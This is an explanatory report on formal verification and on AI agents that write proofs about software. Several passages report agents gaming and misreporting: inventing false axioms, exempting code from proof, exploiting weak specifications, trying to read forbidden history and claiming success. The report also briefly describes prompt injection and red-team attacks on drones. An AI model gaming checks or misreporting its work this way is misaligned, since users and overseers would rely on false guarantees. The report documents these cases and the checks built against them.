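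Fisher's programme tested the argument on an uncrewed helicopter. The U.S. Army's *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* describes how a red team of professional attackers took control of the helicopter through its flight-control computer. A second team then rebuilt parts of the system with formal methods. The red team had six weeks of unrestricted access to the new version and couldn't hack it. Even when allowed to start inside a non-essential part of the helicopter's software, the attackers couldn't spread from there or disrupt the flight.

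Six weeks without a break-in is only a test result, and the attackers were people, not AI systems. The rebuilt helicopter also had a better design, with separate compartments, so the experiment can't show how much the proofs contributed. It does show that the approach can work on a real vehicle. Fisher later ran the DARPA office that developed these tools and, according to DARPA, announced a fund there to help defence companies adopt them.

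### Finding and patching with AI

Defenders can also use AI models to find flaws before attackers do. The Next Web quotes Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, as saying that defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all". Defenders have some advantages because they can search a program before they release it, they know the code, and they need only fix what they find. This approach also works today on programs with millions of lines of code, which nobody knows how to verify completely at a reasonable cost.

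AI systems can write the patches too. DARPA ran a two-year contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. In the final in August 2025, the seven competing systems together found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in open-source software, and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that the organizers had not planted. Each task cost about $150 on average.

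Galois calls this an arms race that defenders will lose, because an attacker needs only one usable bug while defenders must find them all. Galois does verification work, so it has an interest in this conclusion. A small model shows when the argument holds.

Suppose a program has N flaws that an attacker could use. The defender removes each with probability p, and the attacker finds each survivor with probability q. A given flaw then lets the attacker in with probability (1 − p)q and fails to do so with probability 1 − (1 − p)q. If the flaws are independent of one another, all N fail him with probability (1 − (1 − p)q)^N. The probability that he finds at least one way in is therefore:

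*P = 1 − (1 − (1 − p)q)^N*

For a program with 100 flaws, this gives the following results:

| Flaws the defender removes (p) | Attacker finds 5% of survivors | Attacker finds 50% of survivors | Attacker finds all survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 22% | 92% | 99% |
| 99% | 5% | 39% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 5% | 10% |

If a program has 100 flaws and the defender removes 95% of them, about five remain. An attacker who finds, on average, half of the remaining flaws will get in 92% of the time. Removing 99% of the flaws reduces the attacker's chance to 39%, and the defender has to remove 99.9% to reduce it to 5%. Larger programs are harder to defend. With 1,000 flaws, the same attacker gets in 99% of the time even if the defender removes 99% of them.

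The table also shows how better AI models help attackers. If the defender removes 95% of the flaws and the attacker's tools improve from finding 5% of the remaining flaws to finding 50%, the attacker's chance of success rises from 22% to 92%. In this model, the defender can offset that improvement by cutting the number of remaining flaws to about a tenth.

The model leaves out a browser's layers of defence, which help the defender. If an attacker has to get through two independent layers and has a 39% chance at each, he succeeds only 15% of the time. A change of design can also help. Researchers had found several ways out of Firefox's sandbox that relied on the same feature, and Mozilla changed the design to close that route by default instead of repairing each flaw separately. Its engineers later found many attempts to use the route in the AI models' logs, all of which had failed. Mozilla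 hadn't proved that the route was closed, but verification works on the same principle, because an attacker can't exploit a class of flaw that has been removed, however many times he tries.

### When both sides find the same flaws

The formula assumes that the attacker can find flaws the defender missed as easily as any others. If both sides use similar models, this is probably wrong, because the defender's search removes the flaws that such models find easily and leaves the ones they tend to miss. An attacker who finds half of all flaws might then find only 5% of those that remain. With 95% of the flaws removed, the attacker's chance of success would be 22%, not 92%. That chance would be zero if the attacker could find only flaws that the defender also finds and every user had installed the patches.

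There is some evidence that Anthropic and others find the same flaws. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, reviewed the findings whose details Anthropic had published and found that maintainers had patched 18 of them before Anthropic sent its report. Presumably, somebody else had found these flaws or removed them by chance. In another analysis, VulnCheck expects other researchers with AI tools to find many of the same flaws as Anthropic, and asks how many of them attackers will exploit first.

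Attackers will probably find some bugs that defenders missed, because they can search later with newer models. Mythos found hundreds of bugs in Firefox after Opus 4.6 had searched parts of it. Even if developers search a program thoroughly before release, attackers may be able to search it much more effectively a year later. Defenders can repeat their search with each new model, as Mozilla does, but many projects have nobody to do it.

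Overlap also makes delay more dangerous, because the flaws that defenders have found but users have not yet patched are the ones attackers are most likely to find. The probability p in the formula must therefore cover the whole process of finding a flaw, writing a correct patch, releasing it and installing it on users' machines. If a defender finds 95% of the flaws but patches only 80% of those on a given machine, the defender has removed only 76% of that machine's flaws.

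The dashboard suggests that patching is the slowest part. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the figures for 22 May, which can be compared with those for November:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

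The share of vulnerabilities that were patched doubled, but the number still unpatched tripled. Techzine reports that by May maintainers had patched 75 of 530 flaws rated high or critical, only a slightly higher share than for all flaws. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

These figures are hard to interpret because many of the reports were recent, and some are false alarms or concern bugs that maintainers have decided not to fix. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the total of reported vulnerabilities fell between October and November because Anthropic had found many duplicates and stopped counting them. However, a vulnerability counts as patched as soon as the project has a fix, even if few users have installed it. A shortage of maintainers is a simpler explanation for the low number of patches than a problem with the data, which Schneier suspected.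 More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and most open-source projects have far fewer contributors.

Mozilla's results support Holley's optimism for a well-funded project that can fix hundreds of bugs in a month. But no amount of searching can show that every bug has been found, and Mozilla's engineers write that they haven't yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs. Programmers also introduce new bugs as they add code. Mozilla plans to have models examine each new change, which should help.

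### What a proof changes in the model

Finding and patching flaws raises p, the share of flaws that the defender removes. A proof reduces N, the number of flaws there are to find, because it rules out every flaw of a certain kind in the verified code, as long as its assumptions hold. Suppose that two thirds of the 100 flaws are memory errors, roughly the share in Anthropic's public records, and that a proof of memory safety eliminates them, leaving 33. If the defender removes 95% of flaws and the attacker finds half of those that survive, the proof lowers the attacker's chance of finding at least one from 92% to 57%. If the defender removes 99%, the chance falls from 39% to 15%.

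A proof of memory safety for a whole program would help a great deal, but neither it nor a search for bugs would be enough alone, and they work better together. A proof that covers all the important properties of a component could bring its N to zero. Such proofs are practical only for fairly small components, so it matters which of these protect the most.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, focuses on this question in *Vitalik* (Buterin, 2026). Ethereum runs programs that control money and often can't be changed once they are in place, so its developers can't rely on patching later. Buterin disagrees with people who think defenders will simply have to spend more on AI than attackers do. He regards the present wave of AI-found bugs as a severe but temporary problem, and expects defenders to be better off after it than they were before.

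He expects software to divide into a secure core and insecure edges. The core would include the central parts of an operating system and of Ethereum. Developers would keep it as small as possible and use AI to verify it. The edges would contain most of the code, much of it written quickly by AI and full of bugs, but they would run in sandboxes with only the permissions they need. An attacker who took over a game or a photo editor would still have to break into the core to reach the user's money and personal data.

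Buterin also says that proof is most useful for software whose goal is much simpler to state than its implementation. One example is the code that implements a STARK, a cryptographic method for showing that someone ran a program correctly. The code is very complex, but its main security property fits in a sentence: if the check succeeds, the program produced the claimed output, unless someone has broken the underlying cryptography.

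Buterin's plan depends on the core staying small and the boundary around it staying secure, and neither is certain. Users want the photo editor to open their files and the game to take payments, and an attacker could exploit either permission without attacking the core. Buterin presents verification as one more step in a long series of improvements that includes type systems, memory-safe languages, sandboxes and better testing, rather than as a cure for everything. Justin Cappos and Evan Johnson at NYU similarly argue that neither safety restrictions on AI models nor automated patching will be enough, and they recommend memory-safe languages and sandboxes along with verification.

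### Which attacks can a proof stop?

Proofs work best against memory corruption. The property to prove, memory safety, is the same for nearly every program, so nobody has to work out what each program is meant to do. Memory errors are also common. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70% of all security vulnerabilities to them, close to the share in Anthropic's records.

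Ruling out **logic flaws** requires a specification of what the particular program should do. The flaw in wolfSSL was of this kind, because the library accepted certificates that it should have rejected. A memory-safe program can make the same mistake. A proof could exclude it, but only if somebody had written down every condition a certificate must meet to be valid. The same goes for a login that lets in the wrong person or a database that gives one customer another's records.

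**Protocol flaws** lie in the rules by which programs communicate, so even a perfect implementation has them. Formally verifying the design can be enough to find them. When researchers analysed a draft of TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects most web traffic, formal verification helped them find an attack that would have let an adversary impersonate a user. The designers could address the flaw before anyone depended on the final version.

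Verification can prevent some **attacks that make a service unavailable**. Anthropic's list includes a program that an attacker could send into an endless loop, and a proof that every loop ends would have ruled this out. But a proof about a server can't stop an attacker from flooding it with valid requests from many machines at once.

Other attacks don't need a flaw in the program at all:

- **Phishing** deceives a person. If an employee believes a false invoice and pays it, the payment system has worked as specified. Proofs can help a little at the edges. Some login systems use a key that works only on the genuine website, and designers can prove this property of the protocol, so that a fake site gains nothing from an employee who trusts it.
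- **Stolen credentials** let an attacker log in as somebody else. A verified login program must accept the right password, whoever types it. Verified access rules can still limit what each account can reach.
- **Misconfiguration** means that the software is sound but someone has set it up badly, for example by making a private folder public. A proof about the software assumes nothing about such choices, but settings are also precise enough to reason about. Cook's rule that certain data must never leave a region is a property of a configuration as much as of a program.
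- **Malicious updates** replace the program that people verified with another one. The old proof doesn't apply to the new program. A device could refuse any update that came without a proof of its own, but a hostile author could still add harmful behaviour that the specification doesn't forbid.
- **Prompt injection** hides instructions in text that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the system follows the attacker and not its user. Nobody has a precise specification of how a language model should react to every text. Verified software around the model can limit the damage, for instance by blocking payments above a certain amount. Cook warns that the rules themselves may have gaps, so that an AI agent has permission to do something its designers never intended.

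How much verified software could achieve depends on how intrusions begin. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, which covers incidents up to October 2024, found that about 22% of breaches began with the abuse of credentials, 20% with the exploitation of a vulnerability and 16% with phishing. The security company Mandiant's report for 2024 found that 33% of intrusions with an identified cause began with an exploit. The companies investigate different kinds of cases, which may explain much of the difference. On these figures, flawless software would have prevented the first step in a fifth to a third of intrusions.

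Both sets of figures predate the models of 2026. If AI makes exploits easier to develop, their share should rise, but AI also writes convincing phishing messages, so the net effect isn't clear. Even a criminal who gets in by tricking an employee usually wants to reach other machines and accounts, and often needs a software flaw to do so. In the helicopter test, the attackers began inside one compartment and couldn't get any further. Verified boundaries of this kind can limit an intrusion even if the attacker got in by deceiving someone.

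### Proofs about AI models

Some researchers want to go further and prove that AI systems themselves will behave safely, as Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed in *Provably safe systems* (2023). Like proponents of verified software, they argue that even a highly intelligent system can't do what is provably impossible. They conclude that powerful AI systems should run only on hardware and software that come with proofs of safety, and that there is no other way to keep such systems under control.

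In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues write that a proof of this kind would need a specification of what counts as safe, a "world model" that describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a verifier that shows that the system meets the specification in that model. The world model is the main difference from ordinary verification. For a compression library, it only has to cover what a processor does with bytes, for which engineers have exact rules, while for an AI system that designs medicines it has to include the human body.

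A proof establishes something about a model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that nobody can model most of the threats people fear from AI accurately enough for a proof to guarantee anything about the world. In biology, for example, researchers have neither a complete set of rules nor detailed enough data about the starting conditions. Better AI would speed up the search for proofs, but he doesn't expect it to supply the missing rules or data soon.

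Supporters can reply that a useful model need not be complete. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for proofs that give only an upper limit on the probability of harm, and modellers could overstate dangers they can't describe exactly. But that limit is reliable only if the model really does overstate the dangers its builders don't understand, and no proof can establish that. Dickson's objection is much weaker against verified software, because people designed the thing they are modelling.

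The two projects overlap when an AI model runs on verified software. Chlipala expects that a highly capable AI system would have too much freedom of action for anyone to specify concisely what it should do. His argument supports a narrower guarantee that outsiders can't take over the software around the model and replace the model's instructions with their own. This guarantee doesn't cover what the model does with the permissions its owners have given it.

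## What did verification achieve and cost when people wrote the proofs?

Before AI models could write proofs, specialists wrote them by hand. According to *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026), the first operating-system kernel to have its program verified directly was Kit, which was about 300 lines of machine code for an imaginary computer. Later projects verified software that people run, and several published how much work it took.

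### seL4: a kernel that does what its specification allows

In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe a three-layer proof of the seL4 microkernel. The top layer is an abstract specification, which states what each request to the kernel achieves but not how. The middle layer adds the data structures and algorithms, and the bottom layer is the C code, 8,700 lines written by hand for speed. The team proved in Isabelle that each lower layer refines the one above it. The proof holds whatever user programs do, even if they send malicious requests, so no request can crash the kernel, trap it in an endless loop or overflow one of its buffers.

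Most of the work went into invariants, properties that every operation in the kernel has to preserve. The team proved more than 150 of them. One is that whenever a program holds permission to reply to another, the other is waiting for a reply.

Students using the kernel for projects and other engineers adapting it to a second type of processor had already found 16 defects in the C code. Proving the code correct uncovered another 144. Many were simple slips. For example, one chip uses the value 255 to mean "no interrupt", and most of the kernel handled this correctly, but one line checked for zero instead. Many of these slips could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

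The seL4 proof ran to 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, equivalent to ten people working for two years. Eleven of those person-years went into seL4 itself, and nine into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel took another 2.2 person-years, so some accounts give a total of 22. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, puts the total at about 25, including documentation.

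*Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), a paper on LionsOS, an operating system that runs on top of seL4, puts the cost of verifying seL4 at $350 per line of code, or about $3 million in total. Klein and colleagues compare their effort with a rule of thumb of $10,000 per line for a demanding security certificate, which would have cost $87 million and involved much less proof. A rule of thumb is a weak basis for comparison, but verification would still have been cheaper even if the true cost of certification were much lower.

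The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the processor, 600 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of startup code were correct. The team later proved that the binary behaves as the C code does, so the compiler no longer had to be trusted. They also proved that the kernel enforces its access rules and can keep programs from influencing one another. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the proofs had grown to 480,000 lines by 2017. It also reports that seL4 needs 227 processor cycles to pass a message between programs, against 206 for a comparable unverified kernel, which makes seL4 about 10% slower at the task that matters most for a microkernel.

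*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) still calls seL4 the most significant achievement in practical formal verification, seventeen years after it was verified.

### CompCert: a compiler under random attack

A compiler can introduce an error into a correct program. One version of the GCC compiler, for instance, translated a function that compares 1 with 255 so that it reported 1 as the larger number. Xavier Leroy, at the French research institute INRIA, wrote the C compiler CompCert to exclude such errors. Its main theorem is called semantic preservation:

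*If CompCert translates source program S into assembly program T, and S has a defined meaning, then everything T can do is something S could do.*

The theorem applies only to programs with a defined meaning, and a verified compiler doesn't repair faulty ones. C assigns no meaning to a write beyond the end of a buffer, so the theorem doesn't cover what the picture viewer does once the long title has overrun its 64 bytes.

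*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen, Regehr and colleagues, 2011) tested this claim with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program computes and prints a single number. The researchers compiled the same program with several compilers and compared the numbers. If one compiler's number differed from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. The difficult part was generating only programs with one correct answer, because C has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and a random program can easily contain one.

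In three years Csmith found more than 325 bugs. Every compiler it tested, including CompCert, crashed on at least one valid program and silently mistranslated another. But CompCert's mistranslations came from parts that Leroy had not proved correct. Fisher and colleagues trace them to the front end, which reads the source code, and to the description of the processor. Csmith found bugs in the middle part of every other compiler, which rearranges code to make it faster, but none in the middle part of CompCert.

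After Leroy fixed the reported bugs, Yang's team tested the development version of CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no more wrong translations. *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), a blog post on Csmith, quotes the passage reporting this result, which dates it to early 2011. The result applies only to that version and to the kinds of programs Csmith generated at the time, which had no recursion, strings or floating-point numbers.

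This is still some of the best evidence that proofs work in practice. The researchers, who had no stake in the outcome, applied the same test to verified and unverified code, and the bugs they found were in code the proof didn't cover. CompCert took three person-years to develop. The code it produces runs 12% slower than GCC's at a common optimization setting, because Leroy had to prove that every optimization he included was correct. By 2017 companies could buy a licence, and engineers were working to get the compiler approved for aviation software.

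### HACMS: what the red team could and couldn't do

DARPA's HACMS programme worked on a commercial quadcopter before it rebuilt the helicopter that withstood its red team. The red team easily took over the original version of the quadcopter. They connected to it in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves.

Engineers then replaced most of its software with about 80,000 lines of new code, much of it in a language that produces only memory-safe C. They proved three properties of the whole aircraft:

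- The software is memory-safe.
- The quadcopter discards every message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials.
- Every valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually reaches the motor controller.

The third property rules out a quadcopter that simply ignores all messages.

The attackers had six weeks, the source code and all the design documents, but they could attack only by radio and didn't get in. In the next round, the engineers added a camera program running on ordinary, unverified Linux, which seL4 kept separate from the flight software, and gave the attackers full administrator rights over the Linux system. The attackers destroyed the camera program in mid-flight, but the quadcopter kept flying. Their attacks on the helicopter also failed. Fisher and colleagues report that in the last round, neither a hostile mechanic nor a camera with malware already installed could make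 the helicopter leave its permitted area.

Fisher and her co-authors managed the programme, so the attackers' account is a useful check on theirs. Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the red team's final report, credits the engineers with an "unprecedented level of security" against many important kinds of attack, but records that vulnerabilities remained at the end. The attackers could still make one of the aircraft leave its permitted area, because the specification didn't express what its writers had intended. They could also make a ground vehicle hit obstacles, because the model of its brakes was wrong. DARPA had placed much of the security of the radio link outside the programme, and the attackers found weaknesses there. Some engineers had also misunderstood what their verification tools guaranteed.

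The two accounts are reasonably consistent. Attackers could still exploit wrong specifications, inaccurate models and parts that nobody had set out to verify. HACMS therefore supports the fairly strong claim that the verified parts resist remote attacks, even by experts who have read all the code. It gives much less support to the resulting headline about an "unhackable" drone. The programme has ended, but its tools are public, and DARPA says parts of the US government and of the defence and commercial industries have adopted them.

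### HACL* and EverCrypt: verified code in the browser

Encryption code is a good candidate for verification because its specifications already exist. A published standard defines what the SHA-256 algorithm must compute, and a formal version takes 96 lines. Encryption code is also hard to get right. It works with numbers too large for a processor to handle in one piece, and forgetting to carry a digit may make one result in billions wrong, which testing is unlikely to reveal.

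In *HACL∗*, Zinzindohoué, Bhargavan and colleagues present a library of such algorithms, about 7,000 lines of C that a tool generates from verified source code. They proved memory safety and functional correctness. They also proved that secrets never affect which instruction runs next or which memory address the code accesses, which prevents the kind of timing leak that revealed the password letter by letter.

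On ordinary 64-bit computers, the HACL* library was about as fast as the best C code in the unverified libraries OpenSSL and Libsodium for most algorithms, but up to 5.7 times slower than the fastest hand-written assembly code. In one case, a proof made the code faster. An established version of Curve25519, an algorithm for agreeing on a secret key, performed an extra carry step as a precaution. The team removed the step, proved that the answers were still right, and saved about 3,400 cycles each time two computers agree on a key.

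In 2017 Mozilla put this Curve25519 code into Firefox. Mozilla (2017) reported 19,500 operations a second, compared with 15,100 for the code it replaced. That is 29% faster, although Mozilla described it as almost 20%.

Two years later, *EverCrypt* (Protzenko, Parno and colleagues, 2019) closed the speed gap with assembly code. Its C and assembly code are verified against the same specifications, so a program can use whichever suits the machine. Its Curve25519 implementation took 113,614 cycles, about 1% fewer than the fastest unverified version. That unverified version had been published in 2017 as at least 20% faster than its predecessors, but a year later people who compared its answers with those of verified code found several critical bugs in it.

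Protzenko and colleagues also looked at the 24 vulnerabilities that OpenSSL had reported in its encryption library between January 2016 and May 2019. They concluded that EverCrypt's guarantees would have prevented all but one. This conclusion is about types of flaw, because EverCrypt could not simply have replaced OpenSSL. It lacked older algorithms such as RSA that many programs still needed. Its proofs also don't cover attacks like Spectre, and they rely on a large trusted base that includes the verification tool and, for the C code, the compiler.

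Firefox, Linux and the Tezos blockchain have adopted code from EverCrypt, according to *HACL*, Microsoft's page on the project. Of the software in this section, this code is what most readers are likely to have used without noticing.

### Amazon: checking designs first

Engineers in Amazon's cloud division started from a different concern, errors in the design of systems that spread data over thousands of machines. Fisher and colleagues quote the engineers' view that testing was not enough to find the subtle ones. Intuition doesn't help much either, because people dismiss an event that happens once in a million requests, even though it happens about once a second in a service that handles a million requests a second.

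The engineers therefore wrote models of their designs and ran a model checker on them. This takes much less work than proving properties of code, because a model leaves out most of the detail. By 2026 Amazon had also proved properties of some of its code, including s2n-tls and its authorization engine. A fault in either could affect a very large number of customers at once.

### What a line of verified code cost

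Several of these projects published their size and effort. The table also includes two smaller projects from Fisher and colleagues' survey: CertiKOS, a program that runs several operating systems on one machine, and RockSalt, which checks code before a browser runs it. The effort figures are based on 1,700 working hours per year and 40 per week. They include work on the program as well as the proof, and for seL4 also the tools.

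| Project | Lines of code | Lines of code and proof | Effort | Per line of code | Per line of code and proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | 8,700 | 208,700 | 22 person-years | 4 hours | 11 minutes |
| CompCert | not separated | 42,000 | 3 person-years | – | 7 minutes |
| CertiKOS | 2,000 | 20,500 | 1 person-year | 51 minutes | 5 minutes |
| RockSalt | 100 | 10,100 | under 2 person-years | under 34 hours | under 20 minutes |
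| SHA-256 in HACL* | 313 | 622 | about 1 person-week | 8 minutes | 4 minutes |

These are the developers' own estimates, and programmers count lines in different ways. Even so, the time per line of finished code varied far more than the time per line of code and proof together. The first ranged from eight minutes to more than a day, while the second was between four and twenty minutes in every project. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of how people build verified software, mentions a study of seL4 which similarly found that effort grew in proportion to the length of the proof. Some code took much longer per line because it needed more proof. seL4 had 23 lines of proof for each line of C, while SHA-256 had about one.

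The survey also cites a finding that proof length in seL4 grew with the square of the length of the statement being proved. If that holds generally, a specification twice as long needs a proof four times as long. Fisher and colleagues use a similar idea to explain why CompCert took so much less effort than seL4. The correctness of a compiler can be stated in a sentence, whereas the correct behaviour of a kernel takes thousands of lines to specify. CompCert also works in more than ten separate passes, each with its own proof, while the parts of a kernel depend on one another.

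Changing verified code also took a lot of work, for the same reason. When the seL4 team added a request that only combined existing ones, programming it took a day and repairing the proof took less than a week. Interrupts and separate address spaces for programs took several person-months to build and one and a half to two person-years to verify, about a third of all the verification work up to then. The verification took so long because the team had to prove that the new code preserved the old invariants and that the old code preserved the new ones. At that rate, a team that adds features every week could never keep its proofs up to date.

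Because of the cost, people verified components that were small, seldom changed and were widely used. Three million dollars for a kernel comes to three dollars per device if a million devices use it. Few companies would spend that much on an internal payroll program that must change with the next tax law. HACL* was especially well suited to verification because published encryption standards rarely change and three of its algorithms could share the same verified arithmetic.

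The square law also suggests that dividing a specification into ten independent parts of equal length would cut the total proof to a tenth of its size, because each part would need only a hundredth of the original proof. With this in mind, the LionsOS developers built their system from many small modules with simple specifications, and used seL4 to isolate them from each other. They still judged $350 a line too expensive for a complete operating system, and looked to automated provers to do more of the work.

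## How do AI systems write proofs about software?

Writing a proof by hand involves a lot of trial and error. A specialist proposes an invariant, runs the proof tool, reads the error message and tries something else. AI agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs, now do this work too.

### The loop

An agent starts with the code, the specification and access to a proof tool. Suppose the code is Hoare's division program, and the specification requires it always to finish with the right quotient and remainder. The agent might first propose the invariant q ≤ x, read the tool's error, and then try x = r + y × q, which the tool accepts. One error remains because the program never finishes when y is 0. Adding the precondition y ≥ 1 would remove the error, but it would also change the theorem, so the agent should get a person's approval first.

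Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes how a Galois researcher used Claude Code in 2025 to translate an old paper on concurrent programs into Lean. The agent ran Lean, read the errors and corrected its proof, and after several rounds the proof was often right. But the researcher had to direct each stage, and thought the project probably took longer than it would have by hand. The worst mistakes were misunderstandings that caused no error message, which the agent wrote into its comments and later relied on.

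Agents also need informative errors. When a proof fails, Rocq shows what remains to be proved and which facts are available. An SMT solver that runs out of time may give no such detail. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) gave an agent the same programming task in Rocq and Dafny, with 30 minutes for each tool. It finished only with Rocq, and they think the error messages explain the difference. The comparison is only suggestive because it covers one task.

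More recent systems use an ordinary program to control the agent. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes one called CryptoProver, which works on Rust code with the Verus verifier. It gives the agent one module at a time. After each round of edits, it runs Verus itself and ignores the agent's claims of success. It also starts a fresh session for each attempt, because the agent's work got worse as a session grew longer.

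### Splitting a large proof

A long proof consists of lemmas, smaller theorems that support the main one. If lemma A depends on lemma B, one agent can prove A from B's statement while another agent is still proving B. CryptoProver ran four agents at once and did 74 minutes of work in 23 minutes.

Proofs written separately can fail when combined. In one test, Sun and colleagues split a file of 23 lemmas among four agents, which proved 11 of them. The combined file failed because some of the proofs relied on one another in a circle, and nothing showed that this recursion ended. A pipeline therefore has to recheck the whole library after merging the parts.

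A bad plan is a worse problem, because if a lemma is false or the whole approach won't lead to a proof, splitting the work into smaller pieces only creates more useless work. *MAESTRO* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a coordinating agent that oversees a shared collection of Lean lemmas. Agents that fail to prove a lemma must report what they tried and what was missing, and give a counterexample if they think the lemma is false. The coordinator can then add a missing fact, correct a lemma or abandon part of the plan. In one algebra problem, it traced two failures to an early choice of curve and threw out 22 lemmas, 19 of which the agents had already proved. The new plan succeeded 1.4 hours later.

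Li and colleagues also tested splitting without a coordinator. Claude Fable 5 proved 77 of 100 algebra theorems as an ordinary coding agent, 76 with splitting alone and 91 with MAESTRO. Being able to revise the plan seems to have mattered far more than the splitting.

### Why an unreliable prover is good enough

If a model proves a lemma correctly only one time in twenty, and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95^*n*, which reaches 95% after about 60 attempts. A proof checker rejects the failures automatically, so nobody has to read all 60 attempts to find a correct proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) reports that a system called Goedel-Prover made up to 25,600 attempts at its hardest problems.

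Repeated attempts at a proof aren't independent, because a model that misapplies a lemma may fail in the same way every time. Agents therefore use the error messages from failed attempts instead of just trying again.

A checker can also help train the model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. The checker can score proofs automatically, whereas a person or another model has to score essays. Automatic scoring is especially useful because people have written few verified programs for models to learn from.

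Tan trained openly available models this way to write Dafny programs. The share of their answers that passed the verifier rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, partly because the models had learned to exploit weak specifications. For example, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies a specification that requires only a sorted list. Tan then removed the flawed tasks and let the models see the verifier's error messages and try again. In that experiment the share rose from 9.7% to 31.1%, which is probably a better measure of what the models had learned.

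### Shortcuts that pass the checker

An agent can also get a false success without finding a fault in the checker. Proof tools let users leave gaps to fill in later and declare axioms, which the tool accepts without proof. People need these features, but an agent can misuse them.

Sun and colleagues tested an early version of CryptoProver, an AI agent, on curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library that Signal uses. They removed the proofs the library's developers had written, which left 1,178 gaps for the agent to fill. After 52 hours and $1,452, the agent reported that it had proved 97.1% of the library. An audit found that 11 of its proofs relied on axioms it had invented, and that five others had broken proofs elsewhere in the library. Ten of the 11 axioms were false for some inputs. One stated that any bytes were the correct compressed form of any point on the curve.

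The instructions had forbidden new axioms and broken modules, but no program enforced those two rules. A program did enforce a third rule, against changing the specification, and the agent followed it for all 451 rounds. In a fresh session, the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 statements for $45, so lack of ability wasn't the main problem.

CryptoProver now checks for these shortcuts automatically:

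| Shortcut | How CryptoProver catches it |
|---|---|
| Leaving a placeholder instead of a proof ("admit" in Verus, "sorry" in Lean) | It counts the placeholders and requires zero, apart from the approved axioms |
| Adding an axiom | It compares the axioms with a list saved at the start |
| Weakening the theorem | It compares the specification with a saved copy, byte by byte |
| Telling the tool to assume a fact or skip a function | It counts these instructions and rejects any increase |
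| Breaking a proof in another module | It rechecks every edited file, and the whole library at the end |
| Copying an old proof from the project's history | It rejects any round in which the agent reads old source code |
| Changing the proof tool or its settings | It compares those files before and after each round |

Copying an old proof would spoil an experiment on whether the agent can write its own, but it wouldn't harm users, because a copied proof is still valid. The other shortcuts could leave users with a false guarantee. Sun and colleagues point out that these checks catch only the shortcuts they thought of.

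Some shortcuts are hard to ban automatically. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had agents write security software in SPARK at the German company secunet. When an agent couldn't prove part of its code, it told the proof tool to assume the missing facts and reported success. Philipp forbade this, but the agent later began marking parts of the code as exempt from proof. A complete ban on exemptions wouldn't work because SPARK can't model some code, such as network connection handling, so a person has to review the exemptions.

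People also have to read the theorems. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) stop agents working on proofs from editing specifications, axioms or program code unless a person approves the change. They report that models still try to cheat by using unsound assumptions or weaker goals. To guard against bugs in the proof checker, users can run a finished proof through several independently written checkers. A talk on the Lean website lists four for Lean proofs.

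### What people supplied

The cost of an AI-written proof depends on how much people did before the agent started. These are the main projects for which researchers published details in 2026:

| Project | What people supplied | What agents wrote | Model, time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| curve25519-dalek (Sun and colleagues) | Code, contracts for the public functions, a trusted library of definitions and facts, and the order of work | Intermediate specifications and their proofs | Claude Fable 5, 11.4 hours, $467 |
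| chacha20, an encryption algorithm (Sun and colleagues) | Code and a formal version of the published standard | Proofs | Claude Opus 4.8, 15 minutes, $4.14 |
| SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library (Ho and colleagues) | Existing code, translation tools, and design and review of the formal standards and main theorems | Proofs of about 5,100 theorems, invariants and some new code | Several models, a few dollars per line of Rust |
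| Security software in SPARK (Philipp) | Strategic direction, review of specifications, and one finished program with its contracts | The rest of the code, contracts, tests and proofs | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8; 16 hours of supervision and €150 for three modules |
| Interpreter for RISC-V programs (Fang and Xiong) | Requirements in ordinary language and technical settings | Specifications, code, proofs and tests | Claude Opus 4.7, 30 minutes |

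### Proving existing code

The developers of curve25519-dalek had already verified it in what they describe as a focused five-month effort by three people. Sun and colleagues warn against comparing this directly with CryptoProver's 11.4 hours. The five months are calendar time, and CryptoProver began with the contracts, the trusted library and the order of work already in place. It also relied on 48 axioms from the trusted library. Sun and colleagues had developed their method on curve25519-dalek, so the next library may be harder to verify.

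The controls around the agent made a large difference. Without them, the same model ran for 7.4 hours, cost $1,117 and reported that it had finished, but left seven errors. It also tried 38 times to access the project's history. With the controls, the older Claude Opus 4.8 completed the task too, but it took 62 hours and cost $857.

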